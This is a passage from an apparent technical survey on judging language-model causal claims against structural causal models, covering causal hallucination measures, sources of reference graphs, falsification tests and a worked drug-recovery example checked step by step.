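The hospital's percentages illustrate the third premise because they fit both the drug example, in which the drug helps, and an SCM in which doctors assign the drug at random and it does harm. By the first two premises, a lookup gives the same verdict on "the drug raises recovery" in both cases. The claim is true in one and false in the other, so the lookup must either get one wrong or decline to answer. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that such pairs of SCMs are typical.

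Adding trial results to the records would settle many level 2 claims but leave many level 3 claims open because, as *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) notes, no record can show the same noise under two different interventions.

Records can still refute some causal claims because they limit what the effect could be. But the checker has to calculate these limits rather than look them up.

The second premise is the easiest to attack. Textbooks and articles state causal claims outright, and a checker can look up "smoking causes cancer" as easily as a date of birth. Language models appear to depend on such statements. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) found that models identify a causal relation more accurately when texts mention it more often, and that their confidence in a correct relation falls when texts state the reverse relation more often. This is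 some evidence for the "causal parrot" hypothesis, that language models repeat what people have written about causes. It also shows a weakness of lookup, because a mistaken claim can be common. A collection of documents may also contain both "the drug raises recovery" and "the drug lowers recovery", and the checker then needs another way to choose between them.

A critic could go further and put the SCM itself into the knowledge base, which would remove the contrast between a causal model and stored knowledge. The two approaches would still differ in how the checker reaches a verdict. Suppose a language model writes, "Reserving the drug for severely ill patients would raise the overall recovery rate." The hospital may never have considered such a policy, so there may be no document to consult. With an SCM, the checker can replace the relevant equation and work out the resulting distribution,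 as *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes for interventions in general. Here the new equation is X ← Z, which gives the drug to every severely ill patient and to nobody else. The recovery rate is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%. This is the same as the present rate, since 650 of the 1,000 patients in the records recovered, so the claim is contradicted. The rate doesn't change because half of the patients take the drug under either policy and it helps both groups equally.

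An SCM differs from a list of facts mainly in that we can use it to answer questions that no document has addressed. Storing the answers instead of the equations would soon become impractical. In a model with 20 yes-or-no variables, we can leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which makes about 3.5 billion combinations. Twenty equations and a noise distribution cover them all, and the answers they give cannot conflict with one another.

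### Causal models of the language model itself

SCMs of a language model's own behaviour can help to explain or detect hallucinations, but the standard of truth comes from elsewhere.

*CausalGaze* builds a graph of a language model's internal states, linked by the model's attention weights, which control how these states affect one another. The method estimates how much a tiny change in each link would alter the detector's error, adjusts the links accordingly, and then classifies the answer as fact or hallucination. On the TruthfulQA question set, it had a 0.87 probability of ranking a random hallucination above a random correct answer when the answers came from Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.84 for the best earlier method. For Llama-2-7B, both methods scored 0.88.

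Li, Chi and colleagues (2024) switched off language models' attention layers one at a time in *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate*. LLaMA 2-7B-Chat did about 2 percent better on TruthfulQA without its third attention layer, but switching off certain middle layers of the tested models could make hallucination worse.

Zhang and colleagues make hallucination a variable, H, in the SCM. H is whether a language model answers a question about a scene wrongly. An arrow points to H from B, which is whether the scene fits a social stereotype. Other features of the text may affect both B and H, so to isolate the effect of B, they changed only the characters' social attributes, such as gender or age, and compared the answers. In seven language models, B had a significant effect on H. Their SCM describes what makes hallucinations more or less likely, but whether an answer counts as a hallucination is determined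 by the scene, not the SCM.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a causal explanation of hallucination in general. According to the paper, a language model learns P(Y | X) but would need P(Y | do(X)), and so it repeats accidental associations. For example, if a family name often appears alongside some attribute in the training data, the model may give that attribute to a person who doesn't have it. This may well explain some hallucinations, but it fits birthdays badly, because the data contain no pattern in them. The explanation also blurs the distinction between the probabilities of words and the probabilities of the events they describe. A language model learns which words follow which, and those words may include accurate reports of randomised trials. Learning only associations between words therefore doesn't confine it to level 1 claims about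 patients.

### Causal links in stories, and links in reference works

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, tested language models for "causal hallucination", which in event causality identification means inventing causal links between events. On one collection of news stories, GPT-4 correctly classified 94.7% of the event pairs that human annotators had marked as causally linked, but only 41.4% of the other pairs.

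Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, turned this gap into a measure, the causal hallucination rate:

CHR = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

GPT-4's rate in the earlier study would be 53.3 percentage points. Zhao and Yan trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on worked explanations of why events were or were not linked, and its rate fell from about 84 points to 6. The rate measures bias toward one answer, not the number of false claims, so flipping a coin for every pair gives a rate of about zero even though half the answers are wrong.

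Models can also show the opposite tendency, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) call causal neglect in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*. In their tests, GPT-3.5-turbo was 46.8 points more accurate on causal pairs than on non-causal ones in long texts, while Qwen2.5-14B was 49.3 points more accurate on non-causal pairs in short texts.

All these tests use yes-or-no labels for particular events as the reference. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a woman is suspended from her job, returns with a gun and injures a colleague. The label marks the suspension as a cause of the injury. Such a label can refute the claim that the suspension had nothing to do with the injury, but it can't be used to judge a claim about how likely the injury would have been without the suspension. That requires a model of what else might have happened. The method Zhao and colleagues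 propose comes closer. It has two language models judge whether the later event would occur with and without the earlier one, and infers a causal link if the answer is yes more often with the earlier event than without it. But these judgements come from language models, so they can't serve as an independent reference.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) uses "causal hallucination" even more loosely, to describe how language models handle familiar sequences, such as heated ice melting, but fail on unfamiliar ones.

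The term "structural hallucination" sounds more closely related to SCMs than it is. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Boudourides, 2026) uses it for outputs that misrepresent how a reference work connects its entries. Boudourides had GPT-4.1 mini reconstruct parts of three sources, including the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*. The thesaurus cross-references "Permission" to "Consent", but GPT-4.1 mini also listed "Law", "Authority" and "Power", which made three mismatches. Boudourides does not call these extra links false, because the thesaurus is only the chosen standard of comparison. Testing against an SCM is also relative to a chosen reference, but the links in a thesaurus have no equations behind them and imply nothing about actions.

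The number of arrows that a language model gets wrong in a causal graph, which one could count by applying his method, would be a poor guide to the error in the estimated effect. In the drug example extended with price, leaving out the arrow from price to drug-taking doesn't change the estimated effect of the drug, while reversing the arrow between Z and drug-taking, also a single mistake, changes a benefit of 10 percentage points into a harm of 14.

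### Whether "hallucination" is the right word

*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision and notes that, for language models, it now mainly means text that is fabricated, unverifiable or incorrect. A claim fits that description if an SCM contradicts it or leaves it undetermined.

The case for "causal error" is that many of these claims are ordinary reasoning mistakes. A language model that has the whole reference in its prompt and answers 58% instead of 70% has used the wrong formula, and it seems odd to call this a hallucination. González and Nori compare counterfactual answers with an SCM and use the terms consistency and error rates instead. "Hallucination" may also suggest something about the language model's inner workings, which we cannot establish by checking a claim about patients and drugs. *What Hallucinations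 Have We Measured?* (2026), for example, distinguishes "confabulation", where a language model answers wrongly whatever one changes short of retraining it, from "semantic illusion", where it can answer an equivalent question correctly. Comparing "the drug lowers recovery" with the SCM gives the same result in either case, so we would have to ask about the drug in several ways to tell which one produced the sentence.

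The term "causal error" would leave out some claims that the definition covers. "58% of the patients who recovered had taken the drug" contradicts the SCM but isn't a causal claim. On the broad reading, some of the claims that count are also true, and it would be strange to call a true claim an error. The word "hallucination" can include true claims, since Maynez and colleagues already used it for "2016", which was correct but unsupported.

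Reported results are clearest when they give the verdict itself, such as "contradicted by the reference model". "Hallucination relative to an SCM" is useful for comparing these failures with invented citations and unfaithful summaries, provided the writer names the SCM and the reading. "Causal hallucination" is best avoided, because many readers will take it to mean inventing causal links between events in a story.

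## Where the causal model comes from and what follows if it is wrong

A checker with a mistaken causal model will mark some true claims as hallucinations. Suppose the hospital in the drug example never recorded severity, and an analyst draws a graph with the single arrow X → Y and independent noise, as if the drug and recovery had no common cause. This graph has no back-door path, so the analyst adjusts for nothing and treats the recovery rates in the records as the effects of the drug. The analyst then concludes that 58% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug and 72% if no one did, when the true figures are 70% and 60%.

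The verdicts below compare the analyst's graph with two alternatives, each combined with the hospital's data:

| Claim | Severity in the graph and the records | No common cause (the analyst's graph) | Hidden common cause allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Treated patients recover less often" | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| "The drug lowers recovery" | Contradicted | Supported | Undetermined |
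| "The drug raises recovery" | Supported | Contradicted | Undetermined |
| "A treated patient who recovered would probably have recovered without the drug" | Undetermined | Supported | Undetermined |

The analyst went wrong by assuming that nothing like severity exists, and the last column shows that the missing data on severity did not cause the mistake by themselves. The same assumption also settles the counterfactual claim in the last row. With severity in the graph, the probability that the drug was necessary for such a recovery is between 0.17 and 0.76, but under the analyst's graph it is at most 0.48.

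Leaving out a variable can also make a treatment look better than it is. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic that gives treatment 0 to its oldest patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. If treatment 1 lowers the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, 40% of all patients would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. But 37.5% of the patients who get treatment 1 recover, and none of those who get treatment 0 do, so treatment 1 looks better if the model leaves out age.

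### Consistency with a reference, and truth

Hallucination tests in general check whether a claim agrees with a stated reference, not whether it is true, according to Liu and colleagues. A test based on a causal model can therefore label a true claim a hallucination if the model is wrong, and one could object that a definition should never allow this. But if the reference has a date or version, a verdict such as "contradicted by the hospital's 2026 graph" remains correct even if somebody later finds a mistake in the graph.

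This reply is sufficient when the reference defines the world in question, as the rules of chess define chess, because the reference then can't be wrong about that world. If a prompt gives the equations for an imaginary drug and asks what follows from them, it doesn't matter whether any real drug works that way.

The argument is less convincing when we use the verdicts to rank language models, because a mistaken reference favours models that share its mistake. It fails when somebody acts on the verdicts as if they were about real patients. A developer who used the analyst's graph to train a language model out of its "hallucinations" would teach it that a helpful drug does harm. For these uses, we need evidence that the reference is right, and we should be willing to revise it. If a language model contradicts the graph and cites a real trial, a conflict policy that always favours the graph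 would leave the mistake uncorrected.

### Five sources of a reference model

| Source | What it can provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator or game | A complete SCM, which settles claims about probabilities at all three levels | Its world may not resemble the real one |
| Experts | A graph, usually without equations | Omitted variables and disagreement |
| Experiments | The effects of the actions tried, in the population studied | Cost, ethics, and little information about level 3 |
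| Causal discovery from data | Usually a set of possible graphs | Hidden causes and small samples |
| A language model | Suggestions for a graph | Errors shared with the claims it is meant to check |

We know a simulator's equations because somebody wrote them, but we still need texts about the simulated world, and these can introduce errors. In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) draw cases from an SCM and have a language model turn each one into a document such as a clinical note. They found that language models tend to replace unusual facts with typical ones. For example, a model might describe a high earner as a big spender although this person is a low spender in the SCM. Their program therefore extracts the facts from each document, compares them with the SCM's values, and has the document rewritten if they differ. Discarding the bad documents instead would remove mostly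 rare cases and distort the data.

Experts can state their assumptions in a graph, but *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* (2024) describes judging whether those assumptions are plausible as a separate problem and a major source of disagreement between research communities. We can test experts' graphs on a question whose answer we already know. Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024) did this in *Synthesizing subject-matter expertise for variable selection in causal effect estimation*, using the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs. They compared several ways of drawing a graph for the effect on mortality of taking the placebo as instructed, an effect that researchers believe they know with high certainty. If a graph leads to a very different estimate, we have reason to doubt the graph.

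### Markov equivalence

Causal discovery programs infer a graph from data, but several graphs often fit equally well. Suppose a survey asks people whether they exercise, sleep well and are in a good mood. Half of them exercise. Of those who do, 80% sleep well, compared with 20% of the others. Of the people who sleep well, 70% are in a good mood, compared with 30% of those who sleep badly, and these two figures are the same whether or not people exercise. Three graphs can produce these data:

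| Graph | In a good mood if everyone exercised | In a good mood if no one did |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise → Sleep → Mood | 62% | 38% |
| Exercise ← Sleep → Mood | 50% | 50% |
| Exercise ← Sleep ← Mood | 50% | 50% |

These graphs are Markov equivalent because they imply the same single independence, between exercise and mood given sleep, so we can't tell them apart with any amount of survey data of this kind. In a third graph, Exercise → Sleep ← Mood, exercise and mood would be unrelated overall. The survey rules this graph out, since 62% of people who exercise are in a good mood, compared with 38% of those who don't.

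If we assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes, the three graphs are the only ones that fit, and together with the data they form a partial model. "Exercise improves mood" is undetermined because it is true only in the first graph. "Exercise worsens mood" is contradicted because it is false in all three. A program that picked one graph arbitrarily would replace "undetermined" with a verdict that the data do not justify. Park and Lee avoid this in their work on choosing actions by keeping every set of interventions that could be best in at least one possible graph.

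Stronger assumptions can single out one graph. For example, some programs assume that each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this assumption may not be enough if the functions are linear and the noise is normally distributed.

### Graphs drawn from language models

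A language model can generate a candidate causal graph for almost any subject within minutes. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) describes DEMOCRITUS, a program that prompts a language model for topics, causal questions and causal statements, then joins the statements into a graph. From 90,016 statements in nine domains, it extracted 57,390 links. In a separate run on the collapse of the Indus Valley civilisation, one link went from reduced rainfall to lower river discharge. Mahadevan has not validated these graphs against numerical data or experiments and calls them "hypothesis spaces".

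Using such a graph to check a language model can be circular. Suppose the training data include many reports with the analyst's mistake. The language model may then write "the drug lowers recovery" and, when asked for a causal graph, draw a link from the drug to lower recovery. The claim passes the check because the claim and the link came from the same reports. Using a second language model to draw the graph helps little if it learned from those reports too.

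Checking the graph for internal consistency doesn't solve this problem. *PROMETHEUS* (2026), a successor to DEMOCRITUS, treats the extracted graphs as evidence and tests whether models of neighbouring topics fit together. *Odyssey* (2026) also compares the arguments for and against each claim. These tests can reveal contradictions, but they can't detect a mistake that appears consistently throughout the graphs.

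In an early experiment, reported in *A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery*, Sng, Zhang and Mueller (2024) had six language models rate the 18 links of a graph about life expectancy. A language model's ratings contradicted one another in half of the 108 cases. When the researchers supplied a text describing the "true" graph, the share fell to 13.9%. But they didn't have a true graph, so they had written the text from the graph under examination. The experiment therefore shows that language models can become more consistent by following a reference, but it doesn't show that the reference was right or that the ratings became more accurate.

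More recent systems check the language model's suggestions against data. In *CauScientist* (2026), a language model proposes adding, deleting or reversing one arrow at a time. The program rejects any change that creates a cycle, and accepts the others only if they improve a score called BIC, which rewards fit to the data and penalises extra arrows. With only observational data, standard versions of BIC give Markov-equivalent graphs the same score, so the program would reject a reversal that produced an equivalent graph. The version in *CauScientist* can also use experimental data, which may show the correct direction.

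Batool and colleagues combine two graphs. For the first, GPT-4o writes rules for the dataset, such as that clinical measurements cannot affect demographic variables. It then judges each possible arrow ten times and checks the majority answer against its own rules, which makes this part of the process circular. The second graph comes from GES, a causal discovery program that uses only the data. The system keeps arrows that appear in both graphs and scores the disputed ones, giving 65% of the weight to two measures of fit to the data and 35% to GPT-4o's judgments.

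They tested the system on five datasets with accepted causal graphs. The table shows three of the results as F1 scores, where 1 means that a method found every arrow and added no false ones:

| | Alzheimer's disease | Cerebral palsy | Gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only (GES) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o with descriptions of the variables | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Combined system | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

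The combined system did best on every dataset except the gait dataset, where the language model's graph seems to have done more harm than good.

A language model could do well on such tests by having memorised the published graphs. To check for this, Batool and colleagues asked each language model to name the variables in each dataset. GPT-4o named all 11 variables in a well-known cell-signalling dataset, so they reported that dataset separately. GPT-4o named no more than four variables in any of the others. This makes memorisation less likely for those datasets but doesn't rule it out, since a language model may have learned a causal relation without memorising the dataset's variable names.

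The system does not handle hidden common causes, so it could accept the analyst's graph. If the hospital didn't record severity, the drug and recovery would be associated in the data, and a language model would predict that a drug affects recovery. An arrow from the drug to recovery could then appear in both graphs, and the system would keep it without further checks.

Evidence from outside the language model makes the check less circular. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which eight language models judged 17 medical hypotheses and cited supporting articles, which people then checked by hand. The same procedure could provide a source for each arrow in a reference graph, although an article can also be wrong.

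### When experts disagree

Two experts can draw different graphs for the same data. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) simulated two credit officers who judged the same loan applicants using SCMs that differed by one arrow. The officers disagreed on 21.7% of the decisions. The gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants was 59 percentage points with one SCM and 17 with the other, so the choice of SCM also affects how unfair the process looks.

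Álvarez argues against merging such models before drawing conclusions, because merging assumes there is one true SCM and treats disagreement as noise. This argument is stronger for fairness, where people may disagree about values, than for medicine, because whether doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients is a factual question that could be resolved with better records. But merging can hide useful information even in medicine. If one expert's graph includes severity and another's leaves it out, a checker that keeps the graphs separate can report that "the drug lowers recovery" is contradicted by one and supported by the other. Readers then know which assumption to investigate. Claims supported by both graphs don't depend on the dispute.

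### Coarse variables and feedback

A causal model can include every relevant variable and still define one too coarsely. Suppose the drug comes as tablets and injections, and half of the treated patients in each severity group get each form. Tablets have no effect, while injections raise the recovery rate by 20 percentage points. The average effect is 10 points, so all the numbers in the drug example remain correct. But if everyone took tablets, 60% would recover instead of 70%. The reference model should therefore specify what setting X to 1 involves.

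Coarse severity categories cause a different problem, because comparing patients within the "severe" category doesn't fully remove the confounding if doctors favour the sickest of them.

Feedback can also make a causal model contradict true claims. The model in the drug example contradicts "the drug makes the illness milder". Suppose patients on the drug do become less ill within a week, and doctors then stop prescribing it. We can represent this without a cycle by using separate variables for each week: Z₁ → X₁ → Z₂ → X₂. In this new model, the claim is true of severity in the second week.

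Splitting variables by time doesn't solve every problem of this kind. In *Counterfactual spaces* (2026), Park, Yang and Icard criticise the assumption that the variables in an SCM never affect its noise. A model of supply and demand, for example, cannot include everything that affects supply and demand and is also affected by them. They propose a more general framework that defines joint probabilities for events in the actual world and an imagined one. The modeller can decide how much the two worlds have in common, whereas in an SCM they always share their noise.

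The framework can also represent counterfactuals that don't involve interventions, such as backtracking counterfactuals. In one of their examples, a student skips a revision class and fails an exam. We can ask whether the student would have passed if we had observed them attending, rather than forced them to attend. The four verdicts would still work with this kind of reference, but the checker would have to specify how the actual and counterfactual worlds are related. Without that information, many counterfactual claims would be undetermined.

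### What data can test

At level 1, we can test the independences that a graph implies. The analyst's graph, X → Y, implies none, so it fits any records of treatment and outcome. If the hospital also recorded the drug's price, W, the analyst would draw W → X → Y, which implies that price and recovery are independent among treated patients. But 55% of them recover at the high price and 60% at the low price, so the graph is wrong. The test doesn't show how to correct it, since price might affect recovery directly or a hidden variable might affect both treatment and recovery.

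With real data, even a good graph may fail some tests by chance. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) therefore compares a graph with randomly permuted versions. Its experiments include graphs from simulated experts who know the arrows among some of the variables and guess the rest.

A single unusual case can also be evidence against a graph. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, use the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. They score a value x by how unlikely it is to see one at least as extreme:

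S(x) = −log P(a value at least as extreme as x)

Suppose a value has a score of 8, but its only cause in the graph has a score of 3. If the graph is right and nothing has disturbed the link between them, a jump this large typically has a probability of at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. The method requires knowing where the disturbance began, or at least a limit on how many variables it affected directly.

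At level 2, a randomised trial tests the predicted effect directly. A large enough trial of the drug would show recovery rates close to 70% and 60%, which would refute the analyst's 58% and 72%.

Level 3 assumptions are harder to test. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) separates the part of a model that experiments can usually test from the counterfactual part, which it describes as a choice. In its example, a trial gives patients different doses of a drug and scores their health. The average score is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, with the same spread around both. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, well below average. Two SCMs can predict the same trial results but different scores for Alice had she received dose 6. In one, patients who do badly at dose 4 also do badly at dose 6, so she would have scored about 6.9. In the other, they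 do well at dose 6, so she would have scored about 12.6.

We can sometimes use additional information about the patients to decide between such models. Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026), in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, consider characteristics that are related to a patient's noise but have no direct effect on the outcome. Suppose baseline health is one such characteristic, and healthier patients score above average at both doses. We can use each SCM to infer the noise from the scores. Because doses were randomised, equally healthy patients should have the same distribution of noise at both doses. Under the second SCM, healthy patients have mostly positive noise at dose 4 and mostly negative noise at dose 6, so we can reject it.

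Braun and colleagues test whether the recovered noise is independent of treatment, given the patient's characteristics. They applied the test to a trial of HIV drugs that measured two types of immune cell. It clearly rejected a model that reversed patients' outcomes, much like the second SCM for Alice, but could not distinguish between two standard models. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a model is right. The method also works only if we can calculate the noise exactly from the treatment and outcome, which is impossible for a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery.

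Experiments can answer some counterfactual questions directly. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) studies which level 3 distributions researchers can sample through experiments. In the drug example, each doctor could write down whether they would prescribe the drug before a coin flip decides whether the patient gets it. Among patients whose doctors chose the drug but who didn't get it, 48% would recover. This is the share of treated patients who would have recovered without the drug, and we can measure it without recording severity. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) examines what else researchers can determine from such data. But the coin-flip experiment can't measure how often the drug was necessary for a recovery, because that depends on how the same patient would do both with and without it.

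## How a text can be checked against a causal model

To check a text against a partial model, we can expand the earlier four-step procedure to seven steps:

1. Extract the claims, along with any hedges.
2. Assign each claim a level.
3. Match its words to variables and a population.
4. Write the query.
5. Test whether the query is identifiable.
6. Compute the answer or its limits.
7. Return a verdict.

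Researchers have built programs for most of these steps, but none of the programs described below does all seven. To see what each step involves, suppose a language model writes this about the drug example:

> Patients on the medication recovered less often than the others. If every patient took it, only about 58% would recover. One severely ill patient recovered after taking it but would probably have stayed ill without it. The medication may also cause nausea.

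The reference model is the causal graph and the hospital's 1,000 records, including severity. It doesn't include the equations.

### Extracting the claims

The paragraph contains five claims, because the third sentence contains two, one about what happened to a patient and one about what would have happened without the drug. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "it" becomes "the medication" and "otherwise" becomes "without the medication". The words "about", "probably" and "may" have to stay, since they affect whether a claim is true.

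Language models are good at extracting claims from ordinary factual text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 responses they came from. Only one claim misstated its source, and another 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. Causal claims may be harder to extract, because a small change of wording can move them to another level. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that extracted claims can all be true and still misrepresent the original. For example, a program might shorten the second sentence of the paragraph to "about 58% of patients on the medication recover", which would turn a contradicted claim into a supported one.

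Another approach extracts causal links instead of sentences. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to convert answers to open-ended "what if" questions into graphs. GPT-5.4 splits each answer into short statements and connects them with labelled arrows. Labels such as "cause" and "condition" count as causal, while "contrast" and "background" do not. GPT-5.4 then judges whether the answer explicitly states each causal link in the right direction. Saying only that one event followed another doesn't count as stating a causal link.

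People checked samples of these graphs in three audits. They accepted at least 98.7% of the statements but only 88.7% to 92.3% of the arrows, so finding the arrows was harder than finding the statements. These percentages don't measure how many arrows the program missed.

The resulting score is the share of causal links that the answer supports. Wang and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure whether the links exist in the real world. A clearly worded false claim, such as "the medication makes patients less likely to recover", would pass. We could compare the extracted arrows with those in a reference graph, which would catch an invented link from the drug to severity. But this comparison would miss the mistake in "about 58% would recover", because the drug does affect recovery and an arrow has no number attached.

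### Levels, variables and populations

Yu and Zhou give language models a form to fill in when answering a question. A checker could also fill it in for a finished claim to help assign the claim's level. The form requires the causal graph as a list of arrows and exactly one level. Interventional and counterfactual questions also need an explicit do-expression, and counterfactual ones need the values of the variables in both the actual and the imagined world.

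In the example, "recovered less often" is on level 1, and so is "recovered after taking it", because it gives only the order of events. "If every patient took it" is on level 2. "Would probably have stayed ill otherwise" is on level 3, because the patient's recovery is evidence about how they would have done without the drug.

Next, the checker has to find the variables. *Causal-Audit* (2026) has a language model extract four things from a question: the cause that changes, the outcome as worded, a standard name for that outcome, and modifiers such as "more", "less" or "not". For "stayed ill", the standard name would be "recovery", with a marker for negation. This lets the program treat questions about the same outcome alike even when they are worded differently.

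The *Causal-Audit* format has no separate place for the population, though the verdict can depend on it. If "every patient" means the patients in the hospital's records, "about 58%" is wrong, because 70% of them would recover if everyone took the drug. The same figure is correct for the second hospital described earlier, where 80% of patients are severely ill and 58% would recover.

Matching words to variables can also require background knowledge. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) gives the example of a claim that 5G causes infertility. The evidence was a statement that non-ionising radiation does not cause infertility, but the paper's program failed to connect it to the claim because the program had no information that 5G uses this kind of radiation.

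A causal model often has no variables that match the events in a text. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (2026) looked up cause-and-effect pairs from graphs generated by GPT-4o in a reference database. The database had counterparts for both events in only about 2% to 8% of pairs, depending on the method and dataset. A checker with a similarly limited reference would have to return "out of scope" for most claims, which is still better than forcing a match, such as treating nausea as a failure to recover.

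With levels, variables and a population settled, the queries are:

| Claim | Level | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the medication recovered less often than the others | 1 | Is P(Y = 1 \| X = 1) < P(Y = 1 \| X = 0)? |
| If every patient took it, about 58% would recover | 2 | Is P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) close to 0.58? |
| A severely ill patient took it and recovered | 1 | Is there a record with Z = 1, X = 1 and Y = 1? |
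| That patient would probably have stayed ill without it | 3 | Is P(Y₀ = 0 \| X = 1, Y = 1, Z = 1) > 0.5? |
| It may cause nausea | 2 | None, because the model has no variable for nausea |

### Comparing formulas with DoVerifier

The 58% in the second claim is the recovery rate among treated patients, so the language model may have used P(Y | X) instead of P(Y | do(X)). If the output also included the formula, we could check this directly.

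*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DoVerifier, a program that takes a causal graph, a language model's formula and the correct formula, and tries to rewrite the language model's formula into the correct one. It applies every permitted rule of the do-calculus and ordinary probability theory to the language model's formula, then repeats this on each result. Before each do-calculus step, it tests the required d-separation. If it reaches the correct formula, the two are equivalent.

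In the drug example, DoVerifier can turn P(Y | do(X), Z) into P(Y | X, Z), as shown earlier, but it can't turn P(Y | do(X)) into P(Y | X). It would therefore reject P(Y | X) as an answer to what would happen if everyone took the drug.

The program is sound, meaning that any derivation it finds is valid for the given graph, because every step is valid. The search is also complete, meaning that if the rules can turn one formula into the other, the program will eventually find a derivation. It will because a graph with finitely many variables allows only finitely many formulas of the kind the program uses. In practice, He and colleagues limit the number of steps, so the program can miss a long derivation, but any derivation it finds is still valid.

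Each of these formulas is a single probability of the form P(Y | …), where the conditions can be observations or actions. DoVerifier can't derive the adjustment formula, which we need to get the 70%, because that formula is a sum of products. He et al. also argue that DoVerifier can prove every true equivalence between its formulas, because the do-calculus is complete. The completeness theorem doesn't establish this, because it allows derivations that pass through sums and products, which DoVerifier can't use.

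He et al. first tested DoVerifier on over 10,000 pairs of formulas, which they created by applying one to four rules in random graphs, and it recognised every pair as equivalent. This shows that the search works. But all the pairs were equivalent by construction, so the test couldn't show whether the program ever accepts a wrong formula, and the proof of soundness has to rule that out.

They then used it on answers to CLadder, a set of causal questions with known graphs. The table gives the share of formulas that each method accepted as correct:

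| Language model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

Exact matching rejected many correct formulas because they were written differently from the expected answer. GPT-4o made mistakes too. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 88% of the formulas matched the expected answer exactly, but GPT-4o accepted only 66%, so it must have rejected at least 22% of the formulas despite an exact match.

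DoVerifier compares only formulas. CLadder specifies which words stand for which variables and uses a fixed format, so He and colleagues could extract the formulas with simple pattern matching. Our paragraph about the drug contains no formulas, so somebody would first have to complete the steps from extraction to query. Even then, DoVerifier would not calculate the 70%.

### Testing identifiability and computing the answer

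Equivalence is also different from identifiability, because two formulas can be equivalent even when we can't calculate either from the data. He et al. give the example of P(Y | do(X), do(W), Z) and P(Y | do(X), Z), which are equal in some graphs where neither is identifiable.

Programs can test whether a causal effect is identifiable by searching for a do-calculus derivation, but Kivva and colleagues showed that when the data come from separate tables, failing to find one doesn't prove the effect is unidentifiable.

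Both level 1 queries in the table can be computed directly from the hospital's records. The level 2 query is identifiable by adjusting for severity, which gives 70%. The level 3 query is not identifiable. The graph and the records only place the probability between 0.2 and 1, so the claim that the patient would "probably have stayed ill" could be true or false.

We can run a complete SCM as a program. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) does this to create training questions with known answers. For a counterfactual question, its program performs abduction by trying the possible combinations of noise values and keeping those that reproduce the observed facts. It then runs the altered SCM with each remaining combination.

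CauSim uses noise with a limited number of possible values. Suppose U in the drug example also has a limited number, ten equally likely values: 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A severely ill patient who recovered on the drug must have one of the five values below 0.5. Without the drug, the patient would recover with four of these values and stay ill with the fifth, 0.45.

Astorga and colleagues count an answer as correct if it matches any of the possible outcomes. By this rule, "the patient would have recovered" and "the patient would have stayed ill" are both correct, although they contradict each other. But a claim is supported only if it is true for every noise value that fits the evidence, so both claims are undetermined. The claim that there is a 20% chance that the patient would have stayed ill is supported.

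The more lenient rule makes sense for training, where the aim is to reward a language model for finding a possible outcome. Astorga and colleagues also require the model to predict all the variables that the SCM explains, which makes lucky guesses less likely. A checker that used the lenient rule would miss exactly the claims on which the strict and broad readings differ.

CauSim also stops after a fixed number of combinations of noise values. Thirty yes-or-no noise terms have over a billion combinations, so a large model could easily exceed the limit. Under the lenient rule, stopping early can make the program reject a possible answer. Stopping early is more dangerous if a checker requires support, because the program may call a claim supported before reaching a case in which it is false.

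To run an SCM, someone must first write it as code. Astorga and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, translate three descriptions of causal systems into code, with 100 attempts each. An attempt succeeded if the code ran and had the right causal structure. When the language model added one variable at a time, 52 attempts succeeded for a stroke scale, 84 for a small network about lung disease and 74 for one about cancer. When it wrote everything at once, the counts fell to 20, 69 and 51, respectively.

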